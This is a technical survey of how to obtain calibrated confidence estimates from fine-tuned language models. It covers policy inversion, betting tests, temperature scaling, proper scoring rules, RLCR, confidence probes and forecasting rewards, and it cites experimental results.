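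They tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnostic tasks, with 200 cases per task and five repetitions. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the strict test of sufficiency, and recalibrating the stated probabilities didn't help. The failures varied greatly in size. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the condition by 15% on average for Llama and by 5% to 6% for the others. In half of the combinations, the reduction was not clearly different from zero. Nine combinations passed the strict test of monotonicity, six were compatible with a weaker version and one, Llama on childhood fever, failed.

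The models did worse on a check like the one with heavy and light stones. Their probability for a condition often differed from the weighted average of the probabilities they gave after learning one more fact, and the gap was usually much larger than for a simple statistical model trained on the true frequencies. No model was consistently best. Models whose decisions fit their stated probabilities well did not always have probabilities that were consistent with each other, so the recovered probabilities need both tests.

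Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, reversed the procedure. They asked nine models for probabilities, decisions and bets, using 16 questions about each of 500 cases in kidney disease screening, the hidden-role game Werewolf and forecasts of social science experiments. From some of the responses they inferred a single number between 0 and 1 for each case, then used it to predict the remaining responses. For the most capable models, the predictions put 80% to 95% of pairs in the right order. The best models' stated probability alone accounted for more than 90% of this improvement over chance.

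The strongest models changed their decisions close to the instructed threshold, whether the question gave a probability, the penalties for errors or the odds of a bet. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) also found that models' decisions about accepting contracts were roughly rational given the chances of success they stated.

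The same method could test recovered chances. One would use the inversion's result in place of the number that Smolin and Wilder infer, and find the recovered chance at which the model accepts each bet half the time. If this is close to 1/(r + 1) at every r, the recovered chances explain the bets. If it is always somewhat higher, the model may be averse to betting, but its bets would still be consistent with the recovered chances. With a reasoning model, one should offer the bet after the same trace as the answer, because in two models that Smolin and Wilder examined, about half the variation in stated probabilities for the same case came from which reasoning the model happened to write first.

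### What passing would show

A skeptic could accept every result and still say that the recovered number is only a frequency over the questions that the policy treats alike. A table of adjustable scores could pass the first three tests, but few people would say that it has beliefs about stones. In Yamin and colleagues' two tasks with real patient records, even the true probabilities are frequencies of this kind, computed from groups of at least 100 patients with similar recorded features.

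The skeptic is right about those tests. But a person's credence also depends on which situations the person can tell apart, and the grouping behind p(a) likewise depends on the model as well as the questions. The table can use the number only to choose a color. It can't use it to evaluate a bet, or combine the color frequencies with a fact about weight that wasn't in its training data.

In 1926, the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring a belief by its effect on action, chiefly through the odds at which a person would bet. The statistician Leonard Savage later proved that if someone's preferences between uncertain options satisfy certain axioms, that person chooses as though maximizing expected utility under a single set of probabilities. On this approach, a belief is whatever explains a person's choices once the payoffs are known.

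Correctness training suits Savage's approach unusually well, because the payoffs and the penalty are known and only p(a) is left to explain the ideal policy's choices. But the training labels produced those choices directly, so p(a) could explain how the policy came about without affecting what the model does next. Savage's approach also requires a belief to stay the same when the prize changes, and Yamin and colleagues note that a rational agent should act on one belief in every task that concerns the same unknown. The answers used in the inversion therefore can't show on their own that the recovered number is a credence. Bets at several odds that the model wasn't trained on could help show this, because a frequency stored only for choosing colors would give no reason to expect the right betting thresholds.

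Others look for an internal state that functions as a credence. Herrmann and Levinstein, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), require a belief representation to be coherent, both across logical combinations of statements and across rewordings. They cite Ramsey's and Savage's arguments, among many others, that rational degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. But they consider coherence too weak to identify a belief by itself, because an internal quantity that tracks what most people would say could be just as coherent. They also found that a well-known method of searching a model's internal activity for coherent answers was fragile.

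The stone experiment could address this demand if researchers found an internal quantity that predicts the recovered chance for new kinds of stone, then changed it and watched the model's behavior. If the color answers and the bets both shifted to fit a new chance of red, that would be strong evidence that one state guides both. If only the answers shifted, something else probably guides the bets. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether belief requires a particular internal state. They start from *interpretationism*, the view that a system has beliefs exactly when treating it as a rational believer predicts its actions well enough. By that standard, passing all six tests would be good grounds for calling the recovered numbers credences, at least for questions like those tested.

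### Bayesian update or agent

People also disagree about how to interpret the result of KL-penalized training. Korbak and colleagues treat the training as Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior and e^(reward/β) as the weight of the evidence. They conclude that reinforcement learning is not an adequate framework for fine-tuning.

Under this reading, the tuned probability of A is a posterior, but not the probability that A is right. If the evidence were simply that the checker had accepted the response, Bayes' rule would multiply each reference probability by p(a), turning (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) into (0.73, 0.22, 0.05) in the three-answer example. Training multiplies by e^(p(a)/β) instead, which gives (0.968, 0.029, 0.003) at β = 0.1. That multiplier is e^(p(a)) raised to the tenth power, so training is like counting the same piece of evidence ten times. A reader in one forum exchange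 suggested that the weak penalties used in practice amount to counting each example about fifty times. The reply was that the equivalence holds only once training has converged, and that how fast this happens in language models is unknown.

In a 2022 post titled *Take 10: Fine-tuning with RLHF is aesthetically unsatisfying*, Steiner prefers to call the fine-tuned model an agent that steers text towards rewarded outcomes. Training reuses the parts of a well-calibrated predictor to build an optimizer, and loses much of the calibration. Steiner grants that one could also describe the result as a predictor with exaggerated beliefs, and sees no sharp line between prediction and action. The choice between the two descriptions depends on which is more useful.

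Several commenters on the forum version of Korbak and colleagues' argument defended treating the model as an agent. One argued that the best action is not random, so training should often end with a model that always gives the output that looks best given its beliefs. In this commenter's view, developers who want variety should reward it, and the penalty is mainly a practical aid that keeps the model exploring and stops it from changing faster than the reward model can follow. Another commenter disagreed, because feedback may never be good enough to reward truth reliably, and staying close to the original model protects against bad feedback. Staying close is also a principled aim for someone who wants a model that predicts the world. A third commenter thought the dispute came from different views of what a language model is for. Closeness to the original may be valuable in itself if people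 want a source of knowledge, but it is only a means if they want a decision maker.

The objection to randomness is correct about accuracy, but the recovery depends on the small probabilities that the penalty leaves on the weaker answers.

Both sides accept the exponential formula, so we can't use the tuned probabilities to decide between them, and the inversion works equally well under either description. Bets that were not part of training are more informative. If the model is an agent acting on its beliefs, it should bet at odds set by the recovered chance. A predictor of text might instead bet as people in its training data do, at thresholds that depend little on p(a).

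## Obtaining credences without inverting the policy

Inversion is impossible for many finished models because their training run had no penalty, stopped early or collapsed. One alternative is to use the reference model's own probabilities, which requires access to that model but no labels. Another is to recalibrate the tuned model, which requires questions with known answers. A third is to train with a reward for accurate probabilities, which requires control of the training run and usually a lot of compute.

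### Using the reference model's probabilities

Nakkiran and colleagues found that pretrained models are usually well calibrated when they answer in a word or a sentence. The simplest alternative to inverting the policy is therefore to let the tuned model choose the answer and look up the reference model's probability for it. But the reference model lacks what the tuned model learned through reinforcement learning, so its probability can be wrong for questions that only the tuned model can tell apart.

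Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, use the pretrained model less directly. They divide the tuned model's scores by a temperature, chosen to bring its probabilities on unlabelled questions closest to the pretrained model's. Fitting the temperature to all questions makes the tuned model underconfident, because where the two models prefer different answers, the pretrained model's confidence is in its own answer, which is more often wrong. If the pretrained model gives the tuned model's choice less than an equal share of the probability (25% with four options), the best-fitting temperature for that question is infinite, which makes all the options equally likely. Luo and colleagues therefore fit the temperature only to questions where the models agree.

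On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, this reduced the ECE of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct from 23.7% to 8.6%, compared with 9.8% when the temperature was fitted to labelled questions. The method can also use a pretrained model that the tuned model wasn't trained from. With Gemma-3-12B as the guide, GPT-4o's ECE on medical exam questions fell from 21.2% to 7.0%.

Leaving out the disagreements doesn't remove all the bias, because agreement is evidence that an answer is right. Suppose the pretrained model assigns 60% probability to its answer on each of 100 questions and is right on 60. If a better-informed tuned model agrees on 70 of them, perhaps 56 of those 70 answers are right. The method would then aim for a confidence of 0.6 where the accuracy is 0.8. The results on MMLU suggest that this bias can be small. But these models answered without reasoning first. A reasoning model's final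 token mostly copies the answer already reached in its trace, so adjusting the temperature of that token would help much less.

### Recalibrating on labelled questions

Given answers labeled right or wrong, one can choose the temperature that minimizes their average log loss. A more flexible method groups the answers by confidence and replaces each group's confidence with its observed accuracy. If 70 of 100 answers at 0.95 are right, 0.95 becomes 0.7, with a typical sampling error of 0.05.

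This corrects the average confidence, not the confidence in each answer. If the model got 45 of 50 easy questions right and 25 of 50 hard ones among those 100 questions, every answer still gets 0.7. The ECE is now 0, but the easy answers should get 0.9 and the hard ones 0.5. The method can't separate them because the model gave both kinds the same confidence. As long as the correction preserves the order of the confidences, it can't improve the AUROC either. The correction also depends on the mix of questions, so if the next batch is mostly hard, 0.7 will be too high.

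Separating easy answers from hard ones requires more information than a single confidence. A common choice is a classifier, a second model that reads the question and the response and predicts whether the answer is right. A version that takes less compute, the *probe*, applies a simple formula to the tuned model's internal activity. Both learn from labelled responses and can fail on unfamiliar kinds of question.

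### Proper scoring rules

Retraining can change what the model is rewarded for. A *scoring rule* assigns a score to a stated probability once the outcome is known. It is *proper* if no stated probability has a higher average score than the true one, and *strictly proper* if every other stated probability has a lower average score.

Suppose A has a 0.6 chance of being correct, B is the only alternative, and the model puts probability q on A. The average rewards are

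$$\text{correctness: } 0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q,$$

$$\text{Brier: } 1 - 0.6(1-q)^2 - 0.4q^2 = 0.76 - (q-0.6)^2,$$

$$\text{logarithmic: } 0.6\ln q + 0.4\ln(1-q).$$

The correctness reward rises until q = 1. The Brier reward is highest at q = 0.6. The logarithmic reward is also highest there, since its slope, 0.6/q − 0.4/(1 − q), is zero at q = 0.6.

| Probability on A | Correctness | Brier | Logarithmic |
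|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.750 | −0.693 |
| 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.760 | −0.673 |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.720 | −0.778 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.600 | −∞ |

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better, and the reward here is one minus the score. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) uses this reward to train agents that search for evidence before making a forecast, partly because the reward's limited range keeps the training updates from varying too much. The logarithmic reward, which is the pretraining loss with its sign reversed, has no lower limit. For example, a model that gives A a probability of 0.9999 gets a reward of −9.2 if B happens.

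### Rewarding a stated confidence

*Beyond Binary Rewards* introduces *reinforcement learning with calibration rewards* (RLCR), in which the model reasons, answers, analyzes its uncertainty and then states a confidence q. With v = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is v − (q − v)². If the answer has chance p of being correct, the average reward works out to

$$p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

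The best confidence is therefore q = p, which earns p² on average. Since p² increases with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. In the example, answering A with a confidence of 0.6 earns 0.36 on average, and answering B with a confidence of 0.4 earns 0.16.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier part alone, A would receive −0.24 on average, less than the 0 for an answer that is certainly wrong and given with a confidence of 0. The same problem returns if the logarithmic score replaces the Brier part, because A would then receive 0.6 − 0.673 = −0.073 on average, still less than the 0 for a deliberate error.

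The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with a modified GRPO and no KL penalty, so the simple inversion would not have been available. The 20,000 training questions came from HotpotQA, where an answer combines facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions to create real uncertainty. The table compares RLCR with other ways of getting a confidence, on HotpotQA and on six other datasets:

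| Source of confidence | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE | AUROC | ECE, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, stated | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR, stated | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR, answer's token probability | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| RLVR, probe | 63.0% | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| RLVR, classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
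| RLCR, stated | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy, but the ordinary RLVR model's token probability had the highest AUROC there, 0.72. Recalibrating that probability on labelled HotpotQA questions would preserve its AUROC and remove most of its ECE, so retraining may not be worthwhile for familiar questions. RLCR has a clearer advantage on the other datasets, although its ECE of 0.21 there is still large.

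On mathematics, RLCR and the classifier both had an ECE of 0.10, but the classifier had a higher AUROC (0.78 against 0.67). A short round of fine-tuning on written uncertainty analyses before RLCR raised RLCR's AUROC to 0.78 too, but lowered accuracy on other subjects to 43.8%, compared with 52.5% for RLVR.

RLCR's reward improved calibration more than asking the model to analyze its uncertainty did. Asking the RLVR model for the same analysis reduced its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing the analysis from the RLCR model's responses made them less than half as long and raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09. RLCR also made the confidences more coherent. When the model gave different answers to the same HotpotQA question, its confidences in them added up to about 1, though on unfamiliar datasets the sums were often above 1.

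### Why stated confidences cluster

A model's stated confidence is also a trained output, and reinforcement learning can only reinforce outputs the model produces. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per mathematics problem from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. Each model stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of its responses, and stated high confidence in its wrong answers too.

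Calibration rewards change this slowly, because gradient ascent barely moves the probability of a value that the model rarely states, even where that value is correct. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, ECE fell over the run but AUROC did not rise. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on the difficult MinervaMath benchmark than on the easier MATH-500, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

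RLCR does better on the final tests than its training curve suggests. Averaged over eight mathematics benchmarks, the RLCR model had an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.73 for RLVR. The reward still works, although the clustering limits what the model can learn from it.

Wang and colleagues' remedy is to fine-tune the model before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and 1 if the response is right, or 0 if it is wrong. At a success rate of 60%, right responses get 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3, so the average across all responses is still 0.6. They then select equal numbers of responses for every target value, so that training covers the whole confidence scale. The model learns confidence from all the selected responses, but reasoning and answers only from the right ones.

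With this stage added, RLCR's ECE fell from 14.5% to 8.6% on mathematics and from 31.2% to 18.2% on general questions, and its AUROC on mathematics rose to 0.86. ECE and AUROC also improved for the four other training methods that Wang and colleagues tried, with no loss of average accuracy. However, all five methods still had an ECE between 17% and 19% on general questions.

Better sampling can't correct a faulty reward. If v is 1 when a judge approves of the answer and 0 otherwise, the stated confidence that earns the most reward is the probability of approval, not the probability that the answer is correct. Inverting the policy would also return the probability of approval.

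### Learning confidence in a separate network

RLCR uses one set of weights to learn both answers and confidences. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2026) leaves the answering model's training unchanged and uses a small four-layer network to estimate confidence. For each response in an RLVR run, this network receives the model's final-layer activity, both at the last token and averaged over the response. It learns to predict the checker's verdict by minimizing squared error, which is the Brier score again. Because this is supervised learning, it doesn't depend on the model happening to state the right number.

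The researchers tested Qwen3-8B after 120 training steps on mathematics, averaging over five benchmarks, and then on factual questions from five other datasets. The post-hoc network in the table has the same design but learns from new responses that the finished model writes to the training questions. Agreement is the share of ten responses that give the same answer.

| Source of confidence | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE | AUROC | ECE, factual | AUROC, factual |
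|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 53.9% | 0.105 | 0.857 | 0.354 | 0.666 |
| Agreement between samples | 63.8% | 0.129 | 0.904 | 0.322 | 0.739 |
| Post-hoc network | 63.8% | 0.120 | 0.872 | about 0.2 | 0.667 |
| Network trained on the run's responses | 63.8% | 0.096 | 0.896 | about 0.1 | 0.726 |

The separate network ranked mathematics answers about as well as agreement did and was better calibrated, without needing ten responses per question. It added about 0.2 milliseconds to each response. The post-hoc version required another 14 hours of sampling and was less accurate, especially on factual questions. Ni and colleagues suggest that responses from earlier in training help because they include more failures.

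The evidence conflicts on whether RLCR reduces accuracy. Ni and colleagues report a loss of 9.9 percentage points. Wang and colleagues, using the same base model and collection of training problems, found RLCR slightly more accurate than RLVR, at 65.3% against 64.2%. The original experiments showed a loss of about one point on HotpotQA. Nearly all of the loss in Ni and colleagues' result came from four competitions with 145 problems in total. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, RLCR was only 0.4 points behind. RLCR can therefore lose a lot of accuracy, but it does not generally do so.

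A separate network has two drawbacks. It needs access to the model's internal activity, so it can't be used with models available only through an online service. The answering model also never uses the network's output, so that output can predict correctness very well without explaining any of the model's bets or decisions. There is therefore less reason to treat it as the model's credence.

### Training the answer's own probability

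Developers can apply a proper scoring rule to the probability that the model gives its answer, instead of asking it to state its confidence. For choices among fixed options, *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a simple reward, which is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for an incorrect one, minus the probability that the model gave to the option it chose. On average, the resulting update is half the gradient of the Brier score. If p(A) = 0.6 and the model gives A 80%, it gets an average reward of 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 for choosing A and 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 for choosing B, so training moves probability back towards B. At 60/40, both averages are 0 and the policy stops changing. The tuned probabilities are then the credences, so the policy doesn't need to be inverted.

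*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) applies the logarithmic score to models that reason before answering. The model writes a reasoning trace, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability it then gives to the known correct answer, so no answer needs to be sampled. On the ten questions that the model can't tell apart, where A is right on six, B on three and C on one, final probabilities of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) give the highest average reward, −0.90. Traces that left the model 98% sure of A, with 1% each for B and C, would average −1.85. The reward therefore discourages traces that settle on one answer when the model can't be sure of it.

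They trained two models with 3 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems, drawing 32 responses per problem. The table gives accuracy when the model always writes its most probable token, accuracy when it samples at temperature 1, and *perplexity*. Perplexity is calculated from the average log-probability of the tokens in the correct answer, and its best possible value is 1.

| Model and problems | Reward | Most probable answer | Sampled answer | Perplexity |
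|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | Correctness | 42.7% | 41.4% | 13.9 |
| | Log-probability | 43.3% | 34.7% | 2.2 |
| Qwen, MATH | Correctness | 55.9% | 55.4% | 8.3 |
| | Log-probability | 56.8% | 44.2% | 1.6 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | Correctness | 28.6% | 28.5% | 16.9 |
| | Log-probability | 32.4% | 18.0% | 2.3 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | Correctness | 38.3% | 38.6% | 34.9 |
| | Log-probability | 37.9% | 25.8% | 1.8 |

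A model with accurate probabilities should do worse when it samples than when it always gives its most probable answer, so the lower accuracy of sampled answers isn't necessarily a defect. The much lower perplexities show that these models rarely give the correct answer a probability near zero. However, Kwiatkowski and colleagues don't report an ECE, so we don't know whether answers given a probability of 60% are right 60% of the time. The reward also credits only the exact wording of the listed answer, so if that answer is "1/2", any probability the model puts on "0.5" lowers its reward. On long mathematical proofs, the traces shrank from hundreds of tokens to fewer than ten, and the models did no better than with plain supervised fine-tuning.

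Yaldiz and colleagues changed only the final token's training. They found that this token carries almost no confidence information under GRPO, so they removed it from the GRPO update and gave it a separate loss with a weight of 0.001. This loss pushes the token's probability towards 1 when the answer is right and pushes all the options towards equal probability when it is wrong.

In the twelve comparisons described earlier, this lowered the ECE every time, from an average of 13.3% under GRPO to 8.5%. Accuracy changed by −2.7 to +2.5 points. Supervised fine-tuning still had the lowest average ECE, 6.3%.

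Some of the remaining error comes from the loss, which is not a proper scoring rule. For an answer with chance p of being correct among k options, the average target is p + (1 − p)/k. With two options and p = 0.6, the final probability that minimizes the loss is 0.8. Yaldiz and colleagues chose this target so that the label supported by the trace would stay the most probable one. The 8B model was right on 88.5% of the OpenAI Moderation messages, so even perfect training would leave its average confidence 5.8 points too high. Its measured ECE was 7.1%. Solving the target formula for p would correct this part of the error. With two options, p is twice the final probability minus 1.

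### Forecasts and single outcomes

Under a proper scoring rule, the true probability gets the best expected score even if each event happens only once, but single outcomes are noisy. Suppose a team has a 0.6 chance of winning. On average, a forecast of 0.6 has a Brier score 0.01 better than a forecast of 0.7. In a single game, however, 0.7 scores 0.07 better if the team wins, and 0.6 scores 0.13 better if it loses. The standard deviation of the difference is about 0.1, ten times its average, so it takes about 100 independent games for the average difference to equal one standard error.

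Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) ran into this problem in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, when they trained a model to estimate each team's chance of winning an American football game in progress. Rewarding forecasts by the Brier score against the actual result made calibration worse. They say this happened because the reward pulled the model towards whichever result occurred, and because optimizing the final number made the written reasoning incoherent.

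Researchers replaced each game's result with a win rate, the share of past games in similar situations that the team went on to win. If that rate is 0.6, a forecast of 0.6 always scores 0.01 better than a forecast of 0.7. To protect the reasoning, they either had the model answer directly or blocked the updates from reaching the reasoning tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model that answered directly became as well calibrated as the betting market.

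However, the win rate must be estimated from similar past games, and with 100 of them the estimate is typically off by 0.05. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that grouping similar situations leaves some sampling noise in the reward. A plain table of past win rates had the same Brier score as the trained model. In this case, the training taught the model to reproduce known frequencies, which could have been used as credences directly. The approach also doesn't work for events without close precedents.

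Training on single outcomes has worked for other forecasting models. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) greatly improved the calibration of a 14-billion-parameter model with questions from a prediction market. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) rewarded Qwen3-32B with proper scores on real events, which improved its Brier score by 27% and halved its calibration error. The football result may differ because every play in a game shares the same final result, so thousands of plays contain far fewer independent outcomes than thousands of separate questions. Dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, can also cause overconfidence even with a proper score. The football result is therefore a reason for caution about noisy and repeated labels, but it doesn't show that single outcomes can't work.

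### Choosing a method

Someone who has only the tuned model should begin by collecting a few hundred labelled questions from the domain of interest. If the model's internal activity is accessible, a small network or probe trained on it takes little compute to run. Otherwise, the best starting point is usually to sample about ten answers and measure the share that agree. This share ranks answers well on many tasks but is often overconfident, so it should be recalibrated on the labels and checked on a separate set. Without labels, agreement can help decide which answers to review first, but it should not be treated as a probability. For short multiple-choice answers, an unrelated pretrained model can supply a temperature, as Gemma did for GPT-4o.

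Someone with access to both the tuned and reference models can start by checking the training settings. If the run had a working KL penalty, an accurate checker and enough steps to converge, the inversion is worth trying, and its credences can be used if they pass the calibration test on new labelled questions described earlier. If the run had no penalty, the reference model is still useful on questions where the two models agree, but questions where they disagree need labels. With enough labels, one can also fit a formula that predicts correctness from the tuned and reference log-odds. Temperature scaling for two answers is the special case that gives the reference model no weight, so the fit can show whether the reference model improves the predictions.

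If the model can be retrained, the choice of method depends mostly on the form of the answer. With a few fixed options, the Brier or logarithmic score can train their probabilities directly, and the system can still answer with the most probable option. Open-ended answers need a stated confidence, which RLCR can train, preferably after fine-tuning that spreads the confidences across the scale. If any loss of accuracy is unacceptable, a separate network for estimating confidence is safer. For forecasts, training can use proper scores on real outcomes when there are many independent questions, and win rates when the same situations recur. In every case, the algorithm should not divide rewards by the group's standard deviation, and the labels must record whether the answer was right, not whether a judge liked it.
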